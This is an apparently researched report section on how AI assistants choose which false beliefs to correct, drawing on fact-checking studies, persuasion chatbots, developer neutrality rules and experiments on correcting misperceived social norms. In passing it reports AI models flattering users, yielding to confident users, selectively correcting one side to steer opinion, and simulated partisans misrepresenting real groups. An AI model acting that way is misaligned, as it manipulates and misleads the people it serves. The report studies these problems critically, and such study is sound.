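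Fact-checkers usually agree when they check the same claim, but their choices of claims seldom overlap. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) reports that seven news organisations together checked 81 claims from the second presidential debate of 2016, only 24 of which were checked by more than one organisation. Lee and colleagues also describe a comparison of three fact-checkers in which only PolitiFact had assessed claims about the influence of racism. A reader who followed one of the other two could have trusted every verdict without seeing that subject mentioned.

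### What AI systems correct and what they let pass

An AI can answer far more questions than a newsroom, so it has less need to limit how many claims it checks. Users of the social network X can ask its AI system, Grok, whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* examined more than 1.5 million such requests in English, made to Grok and a rival system, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

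In that arrangement, users choose what the AI checks. Grok's requests came mostly from Republicans and Perplexity's mostly from Democrats, but both groups were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both AIs were also more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had found the same difference in accuracy, so the ratings may differ because Republicans' posts contained more mistakes, as with the assistant that corrected 30 supporters and 10 opponents.

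Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 per cent one rated a claim true and the other false. Wack and Warren report a newer version of the study, in which one version of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9 per cent of 188 posts. The professionals agreed with each other on only 59.3 per cent, so the posts people ask about seem to be much harder to judge than campaign advertisements.

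Wack and Warren's study shows how a rule that sounds fair can leave one kind of error uncorrected, which is mistaken doubt about accurate posts. They collected requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared its answers with Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 per cent true, so about half the time people who doubted a post were doubting something Grok judged accurate. Perplexity agreed with more than four-fifths of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts, although two AIs trained on similar text may also share mistakes, as Uscinski suspected journalists do.

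X shows readers a Community Note only if the note says that the post is misleading. In one sample, volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts, and X displayed none of them. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Across 39 organisations, only 8 per cent of verdicts were "true", but at Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, 73.7 per cent of checks confirmed the claim.

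Someone who doubts an accurate report that a court has freed an innocent prisoner from death row is as mistaken as someone who believes an invented one, but Community Notes can correct only the believer. Whether this favours one side of a debate depends on which side doubts more of the true claims about the subject, and nobody has measured that for the death penalty.

How often volunteers wrote notes also varied by subject. Among posts that people had asked Grok to check, they wrote notes on about a fifth of those about politics, crime and health, but only about a ninth of those about the economy or sport. *Request a Note* (2025) found partisan differences between the posts that users asked volunteers to check and the posts that received notes. It also reported signs that volunteers prefer claims that are easy to assess. An AI system with this preference would correct a wrong date in a letter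 about executions but leave the letter's argument about deterrence alone, because that is harder to assess.

In ordinary conversation, an AI may let a mistake pass even when it has the right information. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested this with questions about German politics that took a false claim for granted. Only a GPT model managed to reject false claims when it had strong, accurate knowledge of the subject. Even then it rejected only 57 per cent of those about the far-right party AfD and 52 per cent of those about the Left party, and it did worse for the less extreme parties. The paper suggests that something other than political bias produced the difference, but supporters of different parties would still receive different numbers of corrections.

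AI assistants also let mistakes pass because developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. An assistant that agrees with everyone leaves opinion evenly split and all 40 people mistaken. But an assistant that gives way only to people who sound sure of themselves can shift opinion. Suppose 15 of the 20 mistaken supporters sound hesitant, but only 5 of the 20 mistaken opponents do. If the assistant corrects only the hesitant people, support falls from 50 to 40, even though the assistant favors neither side.

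### Moving people towards the middle

An AI can treat both sides alike and still steer them towards a position its designer chose. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, tested a chatbot designed to make political opinions more moderate. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated how much the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who chose 4 and instructed the bot, a version of GPT-4o, to move everyone else towards 4 in a six-minute conversation.

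The bot had two sets of fact-checked arguments, one for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more. A control group also discussed Ukraine with GPT-4o, which had instructions to make them more confident in what they already thought. Most people in both groups gave the same answer afterwards as before, but on average the bot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control group. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15 per cent, while in the control group it didn't change. A month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study, the effect was still statistically significant.

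In the second experiment, on whether to reduce immigration, people received the same arguments from GPT-4o, from another participant who could earn a dollar by moving them, or as a plain list. All three groups moved towards the middle, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Part of the movement may be regression to the mean, because Walter had again excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, and this time there was no control group without arguments to measure it. If a list works about as well as a conversation, whoever writes the list has most of the influence.

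Walter defends the midpoint of the scale as a target. He thinks it is a natural and neutral reference point because most people want less polarisation but stop agreeing once someone names a particular position. It was also the most common answer before he excluded the people who chose it.

The midpoint is a policy, and choosing it is a value judgement. If the government doubled its aid to Ukraine, the midpoint answer of 4 would stand for twice as much money, and a bot with the same instructions would start arguing for that amount. A survey of Americans in 1850 might have put abolishing slavery at one end of a scale and extending it to every state at the other. A bot that moved people to the middle would have persuaded abolitionists to leave slavery in place where it already existed.

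The bot pushed liberals and conservatives by the same method, giving each person a selection of arguments that favoured one conclusion. A participant who wanted to end the aid heard the case for continuing it, and one who wanted to increase it heard the case for restraint. Counting the bot's arguments for each side might not reveal this, so a test of selective correction has to look at what each person hears as well as at the totals.

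### What happens when people suspect a slant

Users might protect themselves by discounting an AI that they think is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how much a warning weakens a correction. Their 2,144 participants were Americans who held at least one of the six economic misconceptions. Before a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a misconception they held, one group read nothing, a second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, and a third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party. A fourth group read the same warning about training data along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

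Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 with the warning about training data and by 0.86 with the version with Altman, which made the correction 23 and 28 per cent less effective. The general warning made no measurable difference. Without a warning, 34.4 per cent of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who saw the strongest warning. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more to the AI and argued with it more.

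The warnings are themselves an example of selective truth. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only facts and real photographs, and both parties came to see ChatGPT as more biased against them.

Suspicion therefore limits what an AI can do, but it is a weak safeguard. ChatGPT had instructions not to invent evidence, so the warnings mostly protected people's misconceptions. A campaign could also easily defend a false claim by telling its supporters that the AI favors the other side. And a company worried about seeming biased could correct fewer mistakes on heated subjects.

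People sometimes trust an AI at least as much as a human source. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI fact-checks could be more effective than traditional methods at making Republicans less likely to share false information from other Republicans. The AI's brand also affects how people react. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reactions to Grok's fact-checks differed by party when people knew that Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not.

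### Developers' and governments' rules on neutrality

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. By default they should take an objective point of view, and they shouldn't steer users in pursuit of their own agenda. Steering includes selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints, so this rule covers the assistant that mentions the committee's finding only to supporters.

Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026, sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Under it, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally keep its own opinions to itself, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Claude should also share relevant information by default,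 which allows at least some unrequested corrections.

In November 2025 Anthropic also published a test of even-handedness, which used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two requests in each pair received equally good help. It scored 94 per cent itself and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, though both companies have since released newer models. The test doesn't measure how often a model corrects each side, so a model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still point out more of the supporters' mistakes.

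President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report of December 2025 that the government would require vendors to measure political bias in the products they sell to it. The order doesn't apply to the chatbots the public uses, but it may still affect them, because a company may not want to maintain two versions of a model.

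The order's main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause that Trump's opponents tend to favour. Developers who want federal contracts will look hardest for the kind of bias the order names, so a rule against bias can lead them to correct some biases more than others.

In the deterrence case, all three documents would have an assistant give supporters and opponents the same account of the research. But they deal mainly with deliberate slant. If a model learned from text in which people refute one side's mistakes more often than the other's, it could correct that side more often without anyone at the company intending it. The documents also don't settle who decides when evidence is clear enough to state plainly, and for a claim about deterrence that decision matters more than the rest of the rule.

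### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to correct people only when they ask, so that users choose what gets checked instead of the company. This seems to have a good effect on what gets checked, since Grok's users asked about as many accurate posts as inaccurate ones. But the result then depends on who asks. If 15 of the 20 mistaken opponents asked for a check of their belief and only 5 of the 20 mistaken supporters did, support for the death penalty would rise to 60. People also tend to ask about other people's claims rather than their own.

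A company could instead have its assistant correct mistakes in proportion to their effect on the person's verdict, whichever side the verdict favours. Ruth's support for the death penalty moved by 0.4 points for each point her belief in deterrence moved. Suppose she also overestimates the cost of keeping a prisoner for life, but this belief changes her support by only 0.05 points per point. Lowering each belief by 50 points would change her support by 20 points through deterrence and by 2.5 through cost. An assistant with time for only one correction should then correct her belief about deterrence.

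This rule would stop an assistant from correcting trivial mistakes on one side and decisive ones on the other. But the assistant would have to ask Ruth what her view depends on. She might misjudge the answer, and the question would annoy people who only want help with a letter. The rule also has to cover mistakes that count against her verdict. If she wrongly believed that a third of the people on death row were innocent, correcting only her belief about deterrence would weaken the case for her verdict and leave in place an error that also counts against it. As with Omar's two figures about the flood, the assistant should correct both.

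Companies could also publish what their assistants correct. X, for example, releases every Community Note, more than 3.1 million by October 2026, along with the code that decides which ones to display. This let Wack and Warren find the exact setting that keeps notes confirming a post from appearing. Conversations with an assistant are private, but a company could publish counts of corrected claims by subject without revealing anyone's messages.

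Those counts wouldn't show whether one side had made more mistakes, so the company would also have to publish the mistakes its assistant let pass. To find them, the company would need another way to identify mistakes, and that method could have the same slant as the assistant.

An outside auditor could avoid part of this problem by supplying the mistakes. The auditor would write letters for and against the same policy, put an equally serious false claim in each, ask the assistant for help with them, and record how often it corrected each side's claims. If the assistant corrected 80 per cent of one side's mistakes and 60 per cent of the other's, detecting the difference would take about 80 letters per side. Detecting a difference between 80 and 75 per cent would take about 1,100 per side, which would still be practical if software sent them. Repeating the test with hesitant and confident letters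 would show whether the assistant corrects people less often when they sound sure.

The auditor still has to decide which false claims are equally serious, and Uscinski's objection to fact-checkers applies to auditors who share a political outlook. One answer is to have people from each side nominate the other side's mistakes and use only those that both sides accept. Lim's results suggest that the two sides would agree on outright falsehoods but disagree about claims in the middle range, which include many about punishment and immigration. A comparison with deliberative polls, as in DeliberationBench, might detect a shift in opinion that this kind of audit missed.

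For claims in the middle range, an auditor could run a simpler test of whether the assistant describes the same evidence in the same way to everyone. The auditor could send it one letter saying that studies have proved that executions deter murder, and another saying that studies have proved they don't. The assistant should tell both writers, equally firmly, that the committee found the research uninformative.

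## Correcting false beliefs about what other people think

Suppose Ruth has private doubts about the death penalty but never mentions them, because she thinks nearly all her colleagues support it. An assistant shows her a survey of people in her profession, most of whom oppose it. She gives up a false belief on good evidence, as she did with deterrence. But this evidence is about other people's values rather than murder, punishment or innocent prisoners, so it can change what she does without giving her any new reason to think executions right or wrong.

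This could happen in at least three ways. Ruth might say what she has thought all along, because knowing that others agree makes it less risky. If she had sincerely supported executions, she might drop her support to fit in, like Brandt's man who feared for his place at the club. If the mistaken belief was about opponents, correcting it could make her less afraid. Someone who thinks the other political party is ready to use violence may conclude that her own side has to be ready too, and may relax when she learns otherwise.

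Fear is the most similar to the cases in the rest of this report, because what opponents are likely to do affects whether force against them is justified. Safety in numbers and conformity depend on what other people will think of someone.

### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Saudi husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives took a job, and in a national survey of young married men only 4 per cent had a wife working outside the home. The men came in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the other 29 on average.

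In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the researchers paid them for guessing accurately how the others in the room had answered, about three-quarters guessed too low. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and act against their own view.

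The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. At the end, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up to a mobile service that matched women with jobs. The job service was chosen by 23 per cent of the men who weren't given the figure and 32 per cent of those who were. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Their sign-up rate was 21 per cent without the information and about a third with it, while the rate among the other men was 31 per cent without it and no higher with it. The correction seems to have brought the men who had guessed too low up to the level of the others.

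Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among those who had received the information, 16 per cent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6 per cent said their wives had been interviewed for one, compared with 6 and 1 per cent of the other men. The sample was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work. The men who had received the information also still gave higher estimates than the other men of how many neighbours supported women working outside the home.

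A numerical example shows how this can happen without any change in a man's values. Suppose he thinks women should be allowed to work. A job for his wife is worth 30 to him, but each percentage point of neighbours he expects to disapprove lowers that value by 1. If he thinks 40 per cent disapprove, the job is worth 30 − 40 = −10, and he takes the gift card. If he learns that only 13 per cent do, it is worth 30 − 13 = 17, and he signs her up.

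Bursztyn and his co-authors tested whether the men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and asked half of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. Support was 80 per cent by this method and 82 per cent when they asked directly.

One weakness is that agreeing with the statement commits people to little. A man can agree that women should be allowed to work and still think his children would suffer if his wife did. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns for questions about its effect on the family. An assistant that told a husband that 87 per cent of his neighbours agreed with him would need to specify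 the statement they had agreed with.

### Overestimating the other side's support for violence

The Saudi men misjudged people like themselves, and Americans also misjudge their political opponents. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, asked Democrats and Republicans how much they supported political violence and how much they thought the average member of the other party did. Their estimates of the other party's support were 245 to 442 per cent too high. If the true average were 10 on a 100-point scale, people would have put it between about 35 and 54. Democrats and Republicans were wrong by about the same amount.

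In two experiments, the researchers showed a randomly chosen group of participants the other party's real answers next to their own guesses. People who saw the real answers became less supportive of violence, or less willing to take part in it, than people who didn't, and the difference in willingness was still there a month later. The correction had the largest effect on those whose guesses had been furthest off. The researchers' preprint reported falls of 37 per cent in support and 44 per cent in willingness.

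These results fit the explanation from fear. People rarely take their opponents as a model, so it would be odd if Democrats rejected violence in order to be like Republicans. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that a party may help to start a spiral of conflict when it sees a few opponents break the rules and takes them to be typical. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar experiment in Israel. Most Jews and Arabs opposed violence between the groups, but each group greatly underestimated the other's opposition, and citizens who learned the truth became more opposed themselves.

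But conformity may also play a part. The editorial *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes a pilot experiment in which You and Lee corrected people's beliefs about their own party. Partisans thought their side expected them to hate the other side more than most of its members actually wanted. After the correction, hostility and support for partisan violence both fell. Fear of the other side can't easily explain that result, since the participants had learned nothing about the other side.

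Mernyk and colleagues asked separately about defensive violence and violence that the person's own side starts, which suggests a way to tell two explanations apart. If fear drives support for violence, correcting beliefs about opponents should reduce support for defensive violence most. If people are following a general norm against violence, the correction should reduce support for both kinds.

### Whether less hostility means more respect for democracy

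Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested whether people who dislike their political opponents less also treat them more fairly. They invited academics and campaigners to propose short online treatments, received 252 proposals, chose 25 with the help of an expert panel, and randomly assigned 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans to a treatment or a control group. Each outcome was measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

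| Outcome | Average in the control group | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animosity towards the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points |

Nearly all the treatments made people dislike their political opponents less, but very few made them more democratic. Animosity fell most when people watched videos of sympathetic people with different politics, or read about an identity that both parties share. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when people learned that the other party supported such practices much less than they had thought. A video about democracies that had collapsed also worked well. Support for violence fell most when people watched a video in which Democrats and Republicans discover that the other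 side is less extreme than they had expected.

Voelkel and colleagues conclude that support for undemocratic practices and for violence is distinct from animosity, though the treatments that reduced animosity also tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party. So reducing animosity won't necessarily make people respect democratic rules. Similarly, Mernyk and colleagues found that their correction reduced support for violence but left feelings towards the other party unchanged.

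The largest reduction in support for violence in the megastudy was about a quarter of the control group's level, smaller than the reduction in the Mernyk preprint. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that such corrections work. It also reported new experiments that corrected 2,846 Americans' beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. Participants accepted the corrections, but these had no consistent effect on their animosity or on their own support for violence or undemocratic practices. Sceptics found the same pattern with the census figures on immigration.

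Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. Outside an experiment, people nearly always receive some. For example, a voter who has just seen a reassuring poll can turn on the news and watch an opponent threaten someone. The best reason not to dismiss corrections altogether is that Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, found an effect among elected officials, who can do more than ordinary voters to weaken or protect a democracy.

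### Chatbots that speak for the other party

A chatbot can play a member of the other party and answer questions, whereas a survey result is a single number. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) call this synthetic contact in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. One advantage is that people are more willing to talk to an AI playing a political opponent than to a human one. In the first study, participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent and a period of reflecting on their own death. On average, they would accept up to 9.65 minutes of thinking about death to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid an AI playing one.

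In the second study, 500 Democrats and Republicans rated six statements about buying environmentally friendly products from 1 to 5 and estimated how a typical member of the other party would rate them. Democrats thought Republicans opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately favoured them. Each participant then spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy, with the chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, people's estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on the five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People whose estimates improved more also warmed more.

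This study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time. The researchers ran further experiments on warmth, in which a comparison group chatted with an AI about cats and dogs. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's party and opinions separately. Each of the 1,983 American participants chose a political issue and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then talked to them as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with their position.

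| Conversation | Compared with | Warmth towards the other party | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party's chatbot, 500 people | Their own earlier rating | +4.3 | Not measured |
| Other party's chatbot, 679 Democrats | A chat about cats and dogs | +12.2 | Small effect after a week |
| Other party's chatbot, 1,104 Democrats | A chat about cats and dogs | +9.8 | +1.0 after a week, not significant |
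| Other party's chatbot that agrees | Own party's chatbot that agrees | +4.3 | No measurable effect after a month |
| Other party's chatbot that disagrees | Own party's chatbot that agrees | +2.3 | No measurable effect after a month |

The first three rows come from Lira Luttges and colleagues and the last two from Kim and colleagues. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 5.3 points when a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, partly because they felt slightly less warm towards their own. The effect of a disagreeing chatbot from the other party disappeared among people who correctly understood its position. A disagreeing chatbot from people's own party also narrowed the gap, but mainly by making them like that party less.

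The conversations did not change people's moral verdicts in either project. Kim and colleagues asked people for their own position on the issue before and after, and it didn't move. But people's estimate of how far away the other party was fell by 11.3 points after an opponent agreed with them. AI deep canvassing, by contrast, did shift people's views on policy. So far, these projects give little support to the fear that AI will rewrite people's values by telling them what others think.

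After five minutes with a chatbot from the other party, 67 per cent of people chose a real conversation with a political opponent over three minutes of thinking about death, compared with 61 per cent after a chat about cats and dogs. The difference is modest, but it is some evidence about behaviour, because participants had to go through with whatever they chose.

Most of the Americans' new warmth toward the other party had gone within a week, while the Saudi men still thought better of their neighbours' opinions after several months. The men had learned one memorable number about people they met every day, whereas the Americans had talked to an AI about strangers and presumably went back to hearing about them from their usual sources. The follow-ups in the synthetic contact experiments measured warmth, so they don't show how long the Americans remembered what the other party really thought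 about green products.

### How accurate a model's portrait of a group is

The Saudi men received a count of the answers given in their own room. A chatbot playing a Republican has no such count. It generates what a Republican would probably say, based on its training, and this may not match what Republicans think.

Lira Luttges and colleagues checked their chatbots' accuracy by giving them the same six statements. The chatbot playing a Republican averaged 3.08, compared with 3.73 for real Republicans, and the one playing a Democrat averaged 4.58, compared with 4.15 for real Democrats. Each chatbot was more extreme than the party it played. People still became more accurate, and the researchers explain that an imperfect guide can help as long as it is less wrong than the learner.

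The point can be put as a formula. Let e be the error in a person's estimate, g the error in the chatbot's portrait, and s the share of the distance towards the chatbot that the person moves. The new error is

(1 − s) × e + s × g.

Democrats' average estimate of Republicans was off by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the chatbot's portrait was off by about 0.6 in the same direction. A Democrat with the average estimate who moved halfway toward the chatbot's portrait would reduce her error to 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. But a Democrat who already had an accurate picture, perhaps because she had grown up among Republicans, would become less accurate by moving halfway, ending with an error of 0.3.

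Republicans' average estimate of Democrats was off by only 0.24 standard deviations, while the chatbot playing a Democrat was off by 0.56. The researchers' explanation implies that Republicans should have learned nothing from the chatbot, but their accuracy also improved. Individual Republicans may have been wrong in both directions, so that their errors largely cancelled out in the average, and the chatbot may have helped those who were furthest off. Or they may have improved partly because they were answering for the second time. The study had no control group, so there is no way to tell.

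Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, distinguish a model that answers as a member of a group would from one that answers as outsiders imagine a member would. The second kind is a poor source of corrections, because outsiders' mistaken image of the group is what needs correcting.

Researchers assigned AI models the identity of a Democrat or a Republican in several ways and compared their answers with real surveys. Models that received only a short description, such as party, age and education, understated how differently the two parties rate each other. In a survey about how each party thinks the other sees it, some of these models even got the direction wrong. Real partisans overestimate how harshly their opponents judge them, but one model's answers implied that they underestimate it.

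A more elaborate method, using GPT-4o, produced an average gap between the parties' ratings of 1.26, close to the 1.63 among real people. But its simulated partisans were far too alike. Dividing each gap by its reported effect size gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 for the model and 0.74 for people. Someone who talked to several simulated Republicans would learn roughly what the average Republican thinks, but would come to believe that they all think it. Giving the models long, consistent life stories in the form of interviews produced more realistic answers. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

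Another difficulty with the experiment by Kim and colleagues is that the chatbot's opinion depended on each participant's assigned condition. If a Democrat opposed a policy, a chatbot playing a Republican could agree with him whether or not real Republicans did, and he then came to think that Republicans were closer to him. The researchers suggest that such conversations may correct exaggerated ideas of the other party, and for many participants they probably did. But the researchers didn't compare people's new estimates with what the party really thought, and the method would have worked equally well on a Democrat whose first estimate was right. Outside an experiment, it would make people like their opponents by misinforming them about their opponents' opinions.

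An assistant can report a survey and say who was asked, when, and what the question was, which is easier and safer than playing a simulated opponent. The Saudi and Mernyk corrections worked this way. This approach might be less engaging. The megastudy included a fairly plain version, in which a chatbot asked people to guess where the parties stood on various issues and then told them. Judging by the researchers' ranking of the treatments, it was in the weaker half for reducing animosity and undemocratic attitudes, but people could check what it told them.

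### When people overestimate support for a good norm

So far, the corrections have been encouraging because other people turned out to be more tolerant or peaceful than expected. Sometimes they are less tolerant or peaceful than expected, and the same correction then has the opposite effect.

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz et al., 2007) describes an experiment in which researchers left notes at nearly 300 homes in California saying how much electricity the household had used and how much the average neighbour had used. Households that had used more than the average cut back. Those that had used less began to use more, apparently because learning that they had been unusually careful made them feel free to be less so. The researchers called this increase a boomerang effect.

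A moral example is a landlord who would prefer not to let his flat to foreigners. Suppose refusing them is worth 70 to him, and each percentage point of neighbours who would disapprove of the refusal counts 1 against it. He believes that 90 per cent would disapprove, so he decides to let the flat to a foreign family. Then an assistant truthfully tells him that only 60 per cent would. The same reasoning that led the Saudi husband to sign up his wife now leads the landlord to turn the family away, and he too is acting on a value he already held.

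Moral opinions may be less prone to this than electricity use. The Saudi men who had not underestimated their neighbours' support didn't become less likely to sign up their wives when they heard the true figure. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* also gave some participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than they thought. These participants believed the statistics but did not become more hostile or more supportive of violence. Neither result rules out the landlord's case. The first group was small, and the second experiment measured what people said about their opponents, not what they would do once they thought their neighbours wouldn't mind.

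Schultz and colleagues prevented the boomerang effect by adding a smiling face to the notes for households that had used little energy. The face signalled approval regardless of what the neighbours did, and those households kept their consumption low. An assistant could do the same for the landlord by adding that it is wrong to turn people away for being foreign. But then it would be giving him a moral verdict along with the fact, and somebody would have to decide which norms it should endorse.

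An assistant could also correct selectively, by speaking up when people underestimate support for a norm and saying nothing when they overestimate it. This is especially easy here because people make both mistakes about the same norm. If one man underestimates his neighbours' support for women working at 40 per cent and another overestimates it at 95 per cent, an assistant meant to get more women into work could correct only the first. Many people would approve of that choice, but they might not if the company cared about a norm they reject.

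### Acting on one's own values or following the majority

Defenders can say that these corrections respect people's values better than almost anything else an AI could do. In Riyadh, 87 per cent of the men already thought that women should be allowed to work. The information corrected a mistake that had been keeping them from acting on that opinion, and the effect was as large among the men who had supported women's work from the start as in the whole group.

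The mistake also seems to have arisen because men seldom talked about the subject. In another national survey, most Saudi men said they rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives, and these men had much larger misperceptions than those who discussed it often. A correction therefore gives people roughly the information they would have got from talking honestly with their neighbours.

Critics can point to the other 13 per cent of the men, 65 in all, who had said that women should not be allowed to work outside the home. Without the information, 10.7 per cent of them signed up their wives, and with it the rate was 10.9 percentage points higher. With so few men, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the researchers suggest two possible explanations. The information may have changed some of these men's minds, or they may have kept their opinion but acted against it because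 they cared how they looked to others. Either way, they had learned only that most other men disagreed with them, and nobody had given them a reason that bore on women's work.

Learning what the majority thought freed people who had silently agreed with it, but also put pressure on the minority. Critics think that good public argument needs stubborn minorities, and that a machine that tells everyone where the majority stands will produce fewer of them. They can add that majorities have often been wrong. An assistant that truthfully told an American opponent of slavery in 1800 how few of his neighbours agreed with him would not have improved his moral views.

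But other people's opinions can be evidence. If Ruth knew that most judges who had tried murder cases had come to oppose the death penalty, she would have some reason to reconsider, since they may have seen things that she hasn't. That reason would be weaker if the judges had all copied one another, or had all got their opinions from the same few AI systems, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts. So a poll can reasonably prompt Ruth to ask why people think as they do, but it shouldn't settle the question for her. An assistant could reduce the chance that it does by following the figure with the reasons people give.

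Bursztyn and his co-authors didn't ask the men for their opinions again after giving them the information, so their experiment can't show how many changed their minds to match the majority. A better experiment would record people's private opinions and public behavior before and after they get the information.

| Private verdict | Public conduct | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Moves towards the private verdict | The correction freed the person to act |
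| Stays the same | Moves away from the private verdict | Pressure from the majority |
| Moves towards the majority | Moves with it | Conformity, or the person took the majority's view as evidence |

Researchers could separate the two explanations in the last row by asking people why they changed their minds, though people may not know or may prefer to sound thoughtful. They could also wait for opinion to change. Suppose a later survey showed that most of Ruth's colleagues had come to favour executions. If Ruth had merely found the courage to speak, she might fall silent again but would still oppose executions. If she had only been fitting in, she would start supporting them. If she had looked into her colleagues' reasons and found them good, she might be curious about why they had changed their minds, but the new survey alone wouldn't change her view.
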